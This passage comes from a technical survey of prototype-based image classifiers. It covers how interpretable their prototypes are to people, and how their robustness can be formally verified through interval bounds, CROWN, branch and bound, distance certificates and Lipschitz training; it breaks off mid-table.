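A patch showing a red webbed foot could stand for redness, for webbing or for feet. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to find out. They trained a ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that most work in this area uses, and altered one property of each photograph at a time. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, warped the shape with a sine wave, or smoothed away the texture. The importance of property $i$ for prototype $j$ in image $k$ is the resulting fall in similarity,

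$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k},$$

where $\hat g$ is the similarity after the change. An average over the training images, which gives more weight to images that match the prototype well, describes the prototype in general. To make the five properties comparable, they tuned the strength of the changes so that each moved the images equally far in the network's internal space.

For the webbed-foot prototype, hue mattered most and shape mattered little. The test images of other species that matched it strongly showed birds with red feet, webbed or not. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its closest matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour because of its dotted texture. Across all 2,000 prototypes, saturation and contrast had moderate effects, while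 the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. A user therefore cannot apply one general rule, such as "this network relies on colour", to every patch.

For many prototypes, the important property was the one a person would have guessed. Nauta and colleagues selected the misleading cases as examples, so their frequency is unknown. Smoothing the texture can also alter the shape slightly, which makes their effects harder to separate. Nauta and colleagues report that the importance scores generalise from training to test images but, puzzlingly, support this with very small p-values from a t-test, which would normally indicate a difference. The matches among the test images are better evidence, since anyone can see that the feet are red and not webbed.

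### The highlighted patch can be the wrong one

Even a correct description of colour or texture is of little use if the rectangle marks the wrong part of the image. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting methods mark the right pixels. They blackened the pixels that a method marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. The score should fall sharply if the method marks the right pixels.

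They compared the original enlargement method with two alternatives. SmoothGrads averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP, passes the similarity score backwards through the network, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does with a class score. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 prototypes on the bird photographs. The last column counts patches with less than 5% of their area on the bird.

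| Highlighting method | Similarity left, ProtoPNet | Similarity left, ProtoTree | ProtoTree patches almost entirely off the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original enlargement | 0.39 | 0.98 | 35.4% |
| SmoothGrads | 0.37 | 0.91 | 8.7% |
| PRP | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 0.77 | 0.99 | not reported |

For ProtoTree, the original patches were hardly better than random pixels. A user who saw them would conclude that a third of the prototypes had settled on the background, but most of that impression came from how the patches were drawn. An imprecise patch can also hide a real bias, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, a longer version of the study. ProtoPNet did much better, although its photographs were cropped to the bird, which makes the bird harder to miss.

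Deleting the areas that PRP identifies still leaves 78% of the similarity in ProtoTree, averaged over deletions of up to 2% of the image. Removing four fifths of the similarity required deleting about 7% of the image, compared with less than 2% for ProtoPNet with the same underlying network. So even a well-placed small rectangle leaves out much of what ProtoTree responds to.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* why the original method is unreliable. It assumes that the top left vector in the grid describes the top left of the photograph, but in most of the networks researchers had used, every vector depends on every pixel. Shuffling the 49 vectors in ProtoPNet would move the rectangle to a different part of the bird without changing any class score, because the network uses only the vector closest to each prototype, wherever it is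 in the grid.

### What people can and cannot do with prototypes

Success rates in user studies vary widely, largely because the studies set different tasks. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) tested recognition by showing 15 people the prototypes for ten classes of everyday photographs and asking them to guess the class from the ten options. People were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, whose prototypes often come from images of other classes.

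The same people then judged the prototypes one at a time, knowing the class. They rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as totally useful for identifying it. A set of prototypes can still score highly without every member being recognisable, because one clear picture of a snowmobile is enough to identify the class even if the other nine patches show snow.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier's answers. They showed nearly 1,000 participants explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods, and hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and rated their confidence that the answer was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. In the other task, they saw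 four possible answers, each with an explanation, and chose the correct one only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These headline figures do not measure prototypes alone, because half of the methods were heatmaps. For the two prototype networks, however, participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the image the network had matched with it, and their ratings differed from the network's. The presentation favored the networks, because people in the main study made only the last two of ProtoTree's decisions. Pilot participants had found its full tree of 511 decision nodes overwhelming.

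Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that *HIVE* covered only two part-prototype networks on one data set, and that people may not agree on what the points of a rating scale mean. They also criticise the rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the match is in the background. Their study covers six part-prototype networks and three data sets, and separately assesses the clarity of the prototype, its similarity to the matched region and the clarity of the final decision. To test the clarity of prototypes, they show people two from different networks, each with an outline around the region where the match exceeds 70%, and ask which is better. Two of every ten pairs are attention checks.

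Asking people to choose between two prototypes avoids the problem with rating scales, but it only ranks the networks, and the better prototype may still be unclear. Researchers still use ratings. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes for an existing classifier without its training data, asked participants to rate similarity and coherence from 1 to 5, and also to choose which explanation better matched an image.

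*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing shared features. For each of ten bird photographs, participants saw the explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes, without the scores, and had to say which class the network had chosen. With ProtoPNet's explanations they were right 51.5% of the time, no better than chance. So people can often name a class from its prototypes, as in the guessing game, and still be unable to use them to predict the network's choice. Part of the gap must come from the material, since bird species are harder to tell apart than everyday objects, and the two classes were the ones hardest for the network to separate.

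### Four attempts at repair

Nauta and colleagues use their importance scores to clarify each patch with a short text, for example that hue matters and shape does not. This clears up the red foot example, but the user still has to work out which hue or texture is involved, and the text covers only the five properties the researchers chose to alter.

Ma and colleagues show several patches per prototype so that people can look for what the patches have in common. In their method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the network's internal space, with centre $c_j$ and radius $r_j$. Every patch embedding inside the ball counts as an equally good match, and the user sees the training patches that fall inside it. One ProtoPNet prototype for the ruby-throated hummingbird seemed to represent the red throat. The corresponding ProtoConcepts patches included birds without a red throat, which suggested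 that the prototype had more to do with the grey head and its transition to the body. ProtoConcepts was about as accurate as ProtoPNet.

In the two-option test, participants with these explanations were right 62.1% of the time, significantly more often than those with ProtoPNet's, but they were still wrong in more than a third of cases. Because the test used only ten photographs, the result is better evidence of how other people would do on the same questions than of how they would do on new birds.

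Carmichael and colleagues changed the network to guarantee that the patch is correct. Their PixPNet takes its vectors from an earlier layer, where each depends on a limited area of the photograph, and it computes that area exactly. It also replaces the weighted sum with a plain sum over each class's own prototypes. This reduces a full explanation of one class score on the bird data from 4,000 numbers (2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights) to ten.

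Smaller areas reduced accuracy somewhat. PixPNet classified 75.3% of the birds correctly when each vector depended on 9.7% of the image on average, and 79.8% when each depended on 52.5%. An area covering half the image can hardly single out a beak. Carmichael and colleagues measured quality by the share of prototypes whose patch included the same annotated body part in at least 80% of images. In the network with the small areas, this share was 66.9% with their method of locating patches and 48.1% with the original method. They did not test PixPNet with people, and knowing a patch's exact location does not show whether the network responds to the colour or the shape of what is in it.

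The prototype-grounded concept models of April 2026 add names. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, start from concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "blond hair" and then use only these to predict the label. The weakness is that a unit with the name "blond hair" may respond to something else. Their model cuts the image into parts, matches each part with a learned prototype and reads the concepts off a table that lists a picture and a set of concepts for every prototype. If two prototypes in the table have the concept "red", the meaning of "red" in the model is

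$$\text{red} \iff (\text{looks like } x_1) \lor (\text{looks like } x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pictures. To prevent a prototype from carrying information that its picture does not show, the model turns each prototype into its picture and then encodes the picture again before using it.

A user can inspect and correct this table. In one experiment, Colamonaco and colleagues changed 30% of the labels for the digits 3 and 4 in the training data to 1 and 8, which produced some prototypes with the wrong concept. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their entries raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On photographs of faces, a harder task, concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

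The table makes recognition easy to check, because a person can see whether the picture beside "digit is 4" shows a 4. It helps less with shared features, because "looks like" still means similarity in a learned internal space. The question Nauta and colleagues raised about the red foot therefore applies here too. The model also needs concept labels for training. The experiments measured accuracy, not how well people understood the table.

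### Measuring prototype quality without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic measures. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, a study from July 2025, applied 22 of them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet on four data sets. Several are variations on the relative change in a prototype's similarity score $s$ when an image $x$ becomes an altered image $\bar x$:

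$$\frac{|s(x) - s(\bar x)|}{s(x)} .$$

A large change after adding noise outside the highlighted box means that the box leaves out something relevant. If a slight change to the whole image, such as added brightness, blur or JPEG compression, has a large effect, the prototype is unstable. Other measures record how far apart the prototypes are in the internal space, how much of the highlighted area lies off the object, and whether a prototype corresponds to a single annotated body part. The remaining measures describe the size of the explanation. The table shows some of these measures for the bird photographs. A prototype counts as active in an image if its similarity exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity.

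| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per image | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

PIPNet did best overall, with the highest accuracy on all four data sets and the prototypes that were most distinct and most stable under small changes to the image. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this largely to its training, which rewards the network for assigning two altered views of the same patch to the same prototype. PIPNet also allows only positive weights, so a prototype can never count against a class.

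The number of active prototypes makes ProtoPNet look worse than it is. About 99.3% of its final weights are zero, so an average class score depends on roughly 14 prototypes, however many others are active. PIPNet does not always have the fewest active prototypes. On a data set of ten kinds of animals, it had 71 per image, while ProtoPool had three. All three networks were less accurate than in their original papers, partly because Schlinge and colleagues gave them the same settings, including a coarser grid than PIPNet normally uses.

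None of the networks did well at keeping a prototype to one body part. Schlinge and colleagues found that a prototype may seem to show one coherent concept in a single image but usually corresponds to several across the test set. People judged a different design more favourably in *Tell me why* (2025), which builds its prototypes on a visual foundation model, a large network trained in advance for general use. For each prototype, the study examined 50 randomly chosen samples in which it had influenced the answer. On average, 86% of a prototype's samples fitted a single category, such as "beak" or "human". The difference may come from the network or from the measure, since people would count "human" as one category, but it covers many annotated parts.

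### When to call a prototype semantically explicit

The term "semantically explicit" is most useful if it refers only to recognition. A prototype is semantically explicit if most people who know the classes name the right one from the image alone. Anyone using the term should state in advance what share of people is enough.

Testing whether prototypes are meaningful to people requires a blind naming test for each one separately, because a set can be recognisable when most of its members are not. Participants should not see the intended label or the classifier's answer, since *HIVE* showed that people readily accept an explanation for an answer they have been given. They should be able to choose any class or "none of these", because otherwise they would have to match even a vague smudge to the digit it most resembles. The test should also include real images of the class, to check that participants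 can do the task, and images of static, to check that they choose "none of these" when they should.

The test can be small if the prototype is clear. If 29 randomly chosen people all name the right class, that shows with 95% confidence that at least 90% of people would recognise it. If any of them fail, the test needs more people.

To check classification, we only need to run the classifier on the same image. Testing whether people and the classifier rely on the same features requires changing the image. We record which feature people say they recognise, then alter that feature and, separately, alter something else by a similar amount. If the feature matters to the classifier as it does to people, the class score should fall clearly more when that feature is altered. A prototype that passed the naming test but failed this one would still be semantically explicit, but it would be a poor guide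 to how the classifier works.

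## Guarantees around a single image

A proof of local robustness has to cover every change to an image within a set distance, whereas altering one feature of the image and watching the class score tests only a few changes.

### Bounding every unit

A verifier does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. In the max norm, the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an image lets each pixel $x_i$ take any value from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. The verifier passes these ranges through the network, computing a range for every unit. It then computes a range for the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the low end of that range is above zero for every rival, the network assigns every image in the ball to the correct class.

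The cheapest way to do this is interval bound propagation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer of weighted sums, $y = Wx + b$, whose inputs lie between $l$ and $u$:

$$l_y = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

$W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. An output is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are low and those with negative weights are high. The weighted sums then go through a non-linear step, usually ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a range from -1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2.

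These intervals always contain the true values, but they are often far too wide, because they ignore the fact that all units depend on the same pixels. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between -1 and 1, two units and this margin:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad m = 0.2 + h_1 - h_2.$$

The true margin never falls below 0.2, since $h_1$ is always at least as large as $h_2$. Interval propagation bounds $h_1$ between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so it guarantees only that $m \ge -0.8$. That value would require $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$ together, which no $x$ produces. The error can be much larger in deep networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with intervals in part of the calculation, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

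The tighter method, CROWN, keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If the number $z$ entering a ReLU can be anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, CROWN encloses the unit between two straight lines:

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

In the example, we need a lower line for $h_1$ and an upper line for $h_2$. Together they give $m \ge -0.3 + (2\lambda - 0.5)x$. The best slope is $\lambda = 0.25$, which removes $x$ and leaves $m \ge -0.3$. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. The bound of -0.3 is much better than -0.8 but still negative, so there is no proof yet.

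### Splitting the undecided cases

The remaining error comes from units that could be on or off within the ball. Branch and bound picks one such unit and handles the two cases separately. In the example, both units are on when $x \ge 0$, and the margin is $0.2 + x$. When $x < 0$, both are off and the margin is 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, the verifier computes new bounds for each case and splits again wherever they are inconclusive. It also searches for an image with a negative margin, because finding one disproves robustness. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about $10^{15}$. The bounds usually settle large groups of cases early, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

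A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. Interval propagation and CROWN are sound but incomplete without splitting, so when they fail to prove robustness, the network may still be robust, as in the example. In practice, a complete verifier runs with a time limit, so it can also end without an answer.

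SobolBox, an entrant in this year's verification competition, searches sampled inputs for violations and can report that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

That competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of the field's current scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 separate checks, some of them on problems other than image classification. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with splitting, won, as it has every year since 2021. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner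 and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The table shows four of the image benchmarks.

| Images | Networks | Weights per network | Checks | Time limit per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
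| Tiny ImageNet | 1 ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Some of the VGG-16 checks allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units nearly fixed. Vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another, contain more complicated non-linear steps, so the α,β-CROWN team made the two in the benchmark unusually shallow and narrow. These two transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the checks allow each pixel to change by only one 8-bit step.

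A tool's success rate on these benchmarks is also a poor measure of how robust the networks are, because the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a simple bound could settle. For the transformers, it also removed images for which an attack had found an adversarial example.

The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Rounding makes it hard to decide what counts as wrong. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could in principle both be correct. From this year, the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but it can't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference calculation rounds too.

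Memory is another constraint, because standard implementations keep a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single graphics processor. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needed about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Splitting both weights and coefficients between two processors halved peak memory but required the loose intervals described above. Splitting only the weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

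### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Even when the proofs succeed, the results can depend heavily on chance in training. At a radius of 0.007, the results for Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, with a gap of 83 points between the best and the worst network.

The radius explains much of this spread. On average, proofs succeeded for 81.6% of images at a radius of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008, so the share fell by about 30 points for every 0.001. Two networks can therefore differ by 30 points at a fixed radius even if the changes they tolerate differ by only 0.001, a quarter of an 8-bit step. Some of the spread may also come from how hard each network is to analyse, since a check that reached the five-minute limit did not count as a proof. A curve over many radii would be more informative than a score at a single radius.

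Le and Cao compared this spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that many such gains are unconvincing. The lack of confidence intervals is a problem, but Le and Cao's own networks were trained in the ordinary way, and networks trained to be provably robust may vary less.

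One could train several networks and keep the one with the most proofs. To test whether such an advantage holds on other images, Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST, but as low as 0.31 for networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The frost networks differed much less from one another, with a standard deviation of about 6 points at most radii. Sampling alone gives a score on 50 images a standard error of up to 7 points, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. Anyone who picks a network this way should repeat the proofs on images not used in the choice.

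### Many balls at once, and the images outside them

Checking a whole test set one ball at a time is slow. BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, saves time by proving several balls robust together. It analyses each ball separately up to a middle layer, where images of the same class have become more alike, and combines them from that point on. Merging the balls at the pixel level would not work, because even similar digits are far apart there, and the merged region would contain many images outside every ball.

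It groups images by activation pattern, the record of which units are on or off. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. If it fails, the verifier identifies one suspect ball, analyses it separately and continues with the rest. It also uses results from earlier groups to set the size of later ones. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls individually, and 4.1 times as fast in the best case, where the total time fell from 24 hours to 6. The method remains sound and complete.

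Faster verifiers can check more images, but a score over a list of images guarantees nothing about an image that is not on the list. If the test images are a random sample, the score estimates how often a proof would succeed for new images from the same source. For example, if a verifier succeeds on all 100 images in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 97% of images from that source. We cannot tell from this which new images it would fail on, and the estimate does not apply to images from another source, such as a different camera.

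The balls cover very little of the input space. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* reports that the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in the max norm, and that most images are much further from their nearest neighbour. Balls of radius 0.1 around all 10,000 test images would therefore not touch. A newly written 7 will almost certainly lie outside all of them, so it needs its own proof, which could take minutes with a general-purpose verifier.

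### A certificate from two distances

Nearest-prototype classifiers make that proof almost free, because the distances they compute to their stored prototypes already contain a guarantee.

Let $d_+$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and $d_-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Suppose someone moves the input by a distance $r$ to $x'$. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The new point is therefore at most $d_+ + r$ from the correct prototype and at least $d_- - r$ from every prototype of another class. The answer stays correct as long as $d_+ + r < d_- - r$, which means

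$$r < \frac{d_- - d_+}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius, meaning that no smaller change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. The calculation uses the prototypes as reference points, but the certified ball is centred on the input, and every other input has its own radius. If the correct class is unknown, the same calculation with the winning class gives a distance within which the answer stays the same, though that answer may be wrong.

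For example, if one prototype is at (0, 0), a prototype of another class is at (4, 0) and the input is at (1, 2), then $d_+ = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$ and $d_- = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.606$, so the certified radius is 0.685. The decision boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes, and the input is exactly 1 away from it. The certificate is correct, but its radius is almost a third smaller than the true distance.

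The triangle inequality allows for the worst case, in which one move leads directly away from the correct prototype and directly towards the other. These directions differ at (1, 2). They are the same at (1, 0), which lies on the line between the prototypes, so the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, which is 1. At (1, 10) the formula gives only 0.195, although the boundary is still 1 away.

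For two prototypes a distance $D$ apart, the exact Euclidean distance to the boundary follows from a formula that Voráček and Hein use:

$$\frac{d_-^2 - d_+^2}{2D} = \frac{d_- - d_+}{2}\cdot\frac{d_- + d_+}{D}.$$

In the example this is $(13 - 5)/8 = 1$. The last factor shows how much the simple certificate understates the radius. It is close to 1 when the input is near the line between the prototypes and large when the input is far from both. Images can differ from every prototype in hundreds of dimensions, so the factor is usually large. For one of Voráček and Hein's MNIST classifiers, the simple formula gave an average radius of 0.39 over the test set, while the exact average was 1.99.

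With many prototypes, the boundary consists of pieces of many such planes, and finding the nearest point on it requires solving small optimisation problems. Voráček and Hein first compute quick lower bounds, which rule out most rival prototypes. They also require pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, because the nearest point on the boundary may otherwise not be a possible image. Computing an exact Euclidean radius then took about half a second per MNIST image.

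### What these certificates achieved

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved that the simple certificate works for any distance that comes from a norm, and for some more general distances. The certificate's main advantage was speed, because it needs only one extra subtraction after the classifier has computed its distances. A competing method, randomised smoothing, took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to run a neural network on about 100,000 noisy copies. In the same time, the paper's classifier could certify the entire test set.

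Because the certificate takes so little computation, a classifier can use it to check new inputs as they arrive. If an input's certified radius is larger than 0.3, the input can't be the result of altering an image by 0.3 or less so that the classifier labels it differently. Rejecting all other inputs would therefore stop every attack of that size from succeeding. On MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues found that this rule would also reject about 20% of unaltered images.

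The next table compares results on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, equivalent to turning about two and a half black pixels white. The third column gives the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a proof that no change within this radius alters the label.

| Classifier and method of proof | Accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Saralajew and colleagues' prototypes, simple certificate | 95.8% | 34.4% |
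| The same kind of classifier, exact distances | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes, exact distances | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| All training images as prototypes, exact distances | 96.9% | 47.3% |
| Best neural network with a deterministic proof in their comparison | 97.0% | 62.8% |

Better calculation alone nearly doubled the share of images proved robust. Voráček and Hein raised it another six percentage points by choosing prototypes that maximise a tight lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

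This was an impressive result in 2022, but only for simple images and the Euclidean norm. For max-norm changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, the prototype classifiers reached about 80%, compared with 93% for the best neural networks in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10, Saralajew and colleagues' max-norm classifier labelled only 41% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### When the prototypes are inside a network

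The usual remedy for photographs is to compare them in a network's internal space. Voráček and Hein did this with a perceptual distance, which measures how differently a fixed image network responds to two pictures. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 80.3%, and they could certify 40.5% of images against changes up to a set perceptual distance. But when attacks changed the pixels directly, accuracy fell to 49% if each pixel could move by one 8-bit step, and to zero at eight steps.

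The certificate was still correct, but it concerned internal distances. It gives a radius in pixels only if there is a limit on how much the network $\phi$ can stretch small changes. The network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for all images $x$ and $y$. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove that an internal radius of $\epsilon$ then guarantees a radius of $\epsilon/L$ in pixels. The proof takes one line. If the image moves by at most $\epsilon/L$, its internal vector moves by at most $L \cdot \epsilon/L = \epsilon$, and the answer cannot change. With an internal radius of 0.685 and $L = 2$, the pixel radius is 0.342. For a guarantee around one image, it is enough if the limit holds for changes to that image.

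Making $L$ smaller does not automatically make the pixel radius larger. Halving every internal number halves $L$, but it also halves the distances to the prototypes, so the ratio stays the same. To get a larger radius, the network has to keep the classes apart while limiting the stretching.

Khan and colleagues tried to train such networks in a follow-up study from November 2026. For each training image, they add random noise and penalise the network if the internal change exceeds $L$ times the pixel change. They set $L$ to 0.032 and tested networks with and without the penalty. Each was tested with three final classifiers, one of which used a single prototype per class. Their main attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps in the direction that most increases the error while keeping each pixel within the allowed change.

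On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.20 per pixel, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 52.9% accuracy, while all networks without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The penalty barely reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered digits, which was 98.1%.

The benefit was much less clear on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change to an image that let another attack succeed was the same size on average for the prototype classifier with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, a different final classifier did better under projected gradient descent. The penalty also reduced accuracy on unaltered Imagenette images by 8 to 10 points.

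None of these figures is a guarantee, because training checks the constraint only on sampled pairs. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated it. A stronger penalty reduced the violations to 4% and 40%, but CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 67%. Even a network with no violations among the sampled pairs might stretch some other direction much more, and an attacker looks for such directions. Khan and colleagues therefore call their robustness empirical. The 52.9% comes from one attack with a single random start, and a better attack could lower it.

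The theorem and the main attack also use different norms, since the theorem is about Euclidean distance and the attack limits the change to each pixel. If all 784 pixels of a digit change by 0.20, the Euclidean distance is 5.6, so a proof against this attack would need a certified radius of at least 5.6.

The earlier results of Khalid and Paaßen need more caution because they come from experiments with only a single-step attack and with $L = 1$, a value at which the later study found the penalty almost inactive. Khan and colleagues also report that in preliminary runs with $L = 1$ they mistakenly included the penalty in the quantity the attack tried to increase, which made the networks look much more robust than they were. They do not say that these were the published runs.

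This certificate would not apply to many deep prototype networks, even with a proven $L$, because the nearest prototype does not determine their prediction. ProtoPNet and its relatives use weighted sums, in which a prototype with a large weight can contribute more than a closer match. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PIPNet, whose average weights are 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. The paper derives separate robustness bounds for a classifier that combines evidence from several prototypes, but these hold for the version without a deep network in front.

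A network can also satisfy the Lipschitz constraint by construction. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use only operations that can't increase distances, such as multiplication by orthogonal matrices, so $L$ is at most 1 for all inputs. They scaled this design to between one and two billion weights on ImageNet and improved on the proved accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 points at a radius of 1. LipNeXt is not a prototype classifier, but if a nearest-prototype rule used the internal space of such a network, then by the theorem every internal radius would also be a proven radius in pixels. The size of these radii would depend on how far apart the constrained network can keep the prototypes of different classes.

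## Verification in regions around class prototypes

The certificates in the previous section all concern a ball around an input. Zhang and colleagues instead use a large ball around a class's decoded prototype, hoping that one search can cover every recognisable image of the class. Their work extends the DeepGlobal framework, whose 2020 forerunner did not use prototypes or any notion of what an image shows.

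### Tracing an answer back to the pixels

In *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted to verify a network without relying on a test set. They call a network globally robust if its input space contains no adversarial example. They objected to one earlier definition because inputs near the decision boundary always violate it, so no network could meet it. They also objected to an earlier approach that averaged the safe distance over a test set, because the result depended on the choice of images.

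The method works backwards from the network's output. The network predicts class $k$ if the score $y_k is larger than every other score $y_j$. Each score is a weighted sum of the units in the previous layer, so a program can rewrite this condition in terms of those units, then the units in the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels.

The difficulty is the non-linear step, because the rewriting depends on which units are on. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and the scores

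$$y_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0).$$

If both units are on, the network predicts class 0 when $x_1 > x_0 > 0$. If only the first is on, it predicts class 0 when $x_1 > 0$ and $x_0 < 0$. Each activation pattern gives a set of linear inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy them form a flat-sided region in which the predicted class stays the same. Together, these regions describe the classifier completely. But a ReLU network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns, so listing them is impractical for all but the smallest networks.

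### The Sliding Door Network

Sun and colleagues therefore changed the network instead of the search. Their Sliding Door Network divides the units of each layer into groups of equal size. The first group whose values are all positive is the active door, and the network multiplies its values by a constant $\alpha$ (2 in the experiments). The first group whose values are all negative is the inactive door, and the network sets its values to zero. It leaves all other groups unchanged. In the paper's illustration, which has five groups of two units, the second and fifth groups are both all positive, but only the second becomes the active door. The doors can be in different places for different images, hence the name.

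To describe the state of a layer, we only need the positions of its two doors. With $m$ groups, there are $m(m-1)$ ways to place both doors, $2m$ ways to have just one of them and one way to have neither:

$$m(m-1) + 2m + 1 = m^2 + m + 1.$$

The smallest network in the MNIST experiments has 16 groups of four units in its first hidden layer and 12 groups of two in its second. It has 273 × 157 = 42,861 patterns, while the same 88 units with ReLU would have $2^{88}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$. The table shows the four sizes that Sun and colleagues tested, each beside an ordinary network with the same number of units.

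| Groups in the two layers | Units | Patterns with sliding doors | Patterns with ReLU | Accuracy with sliding doors | Accuracy of ordinary network |
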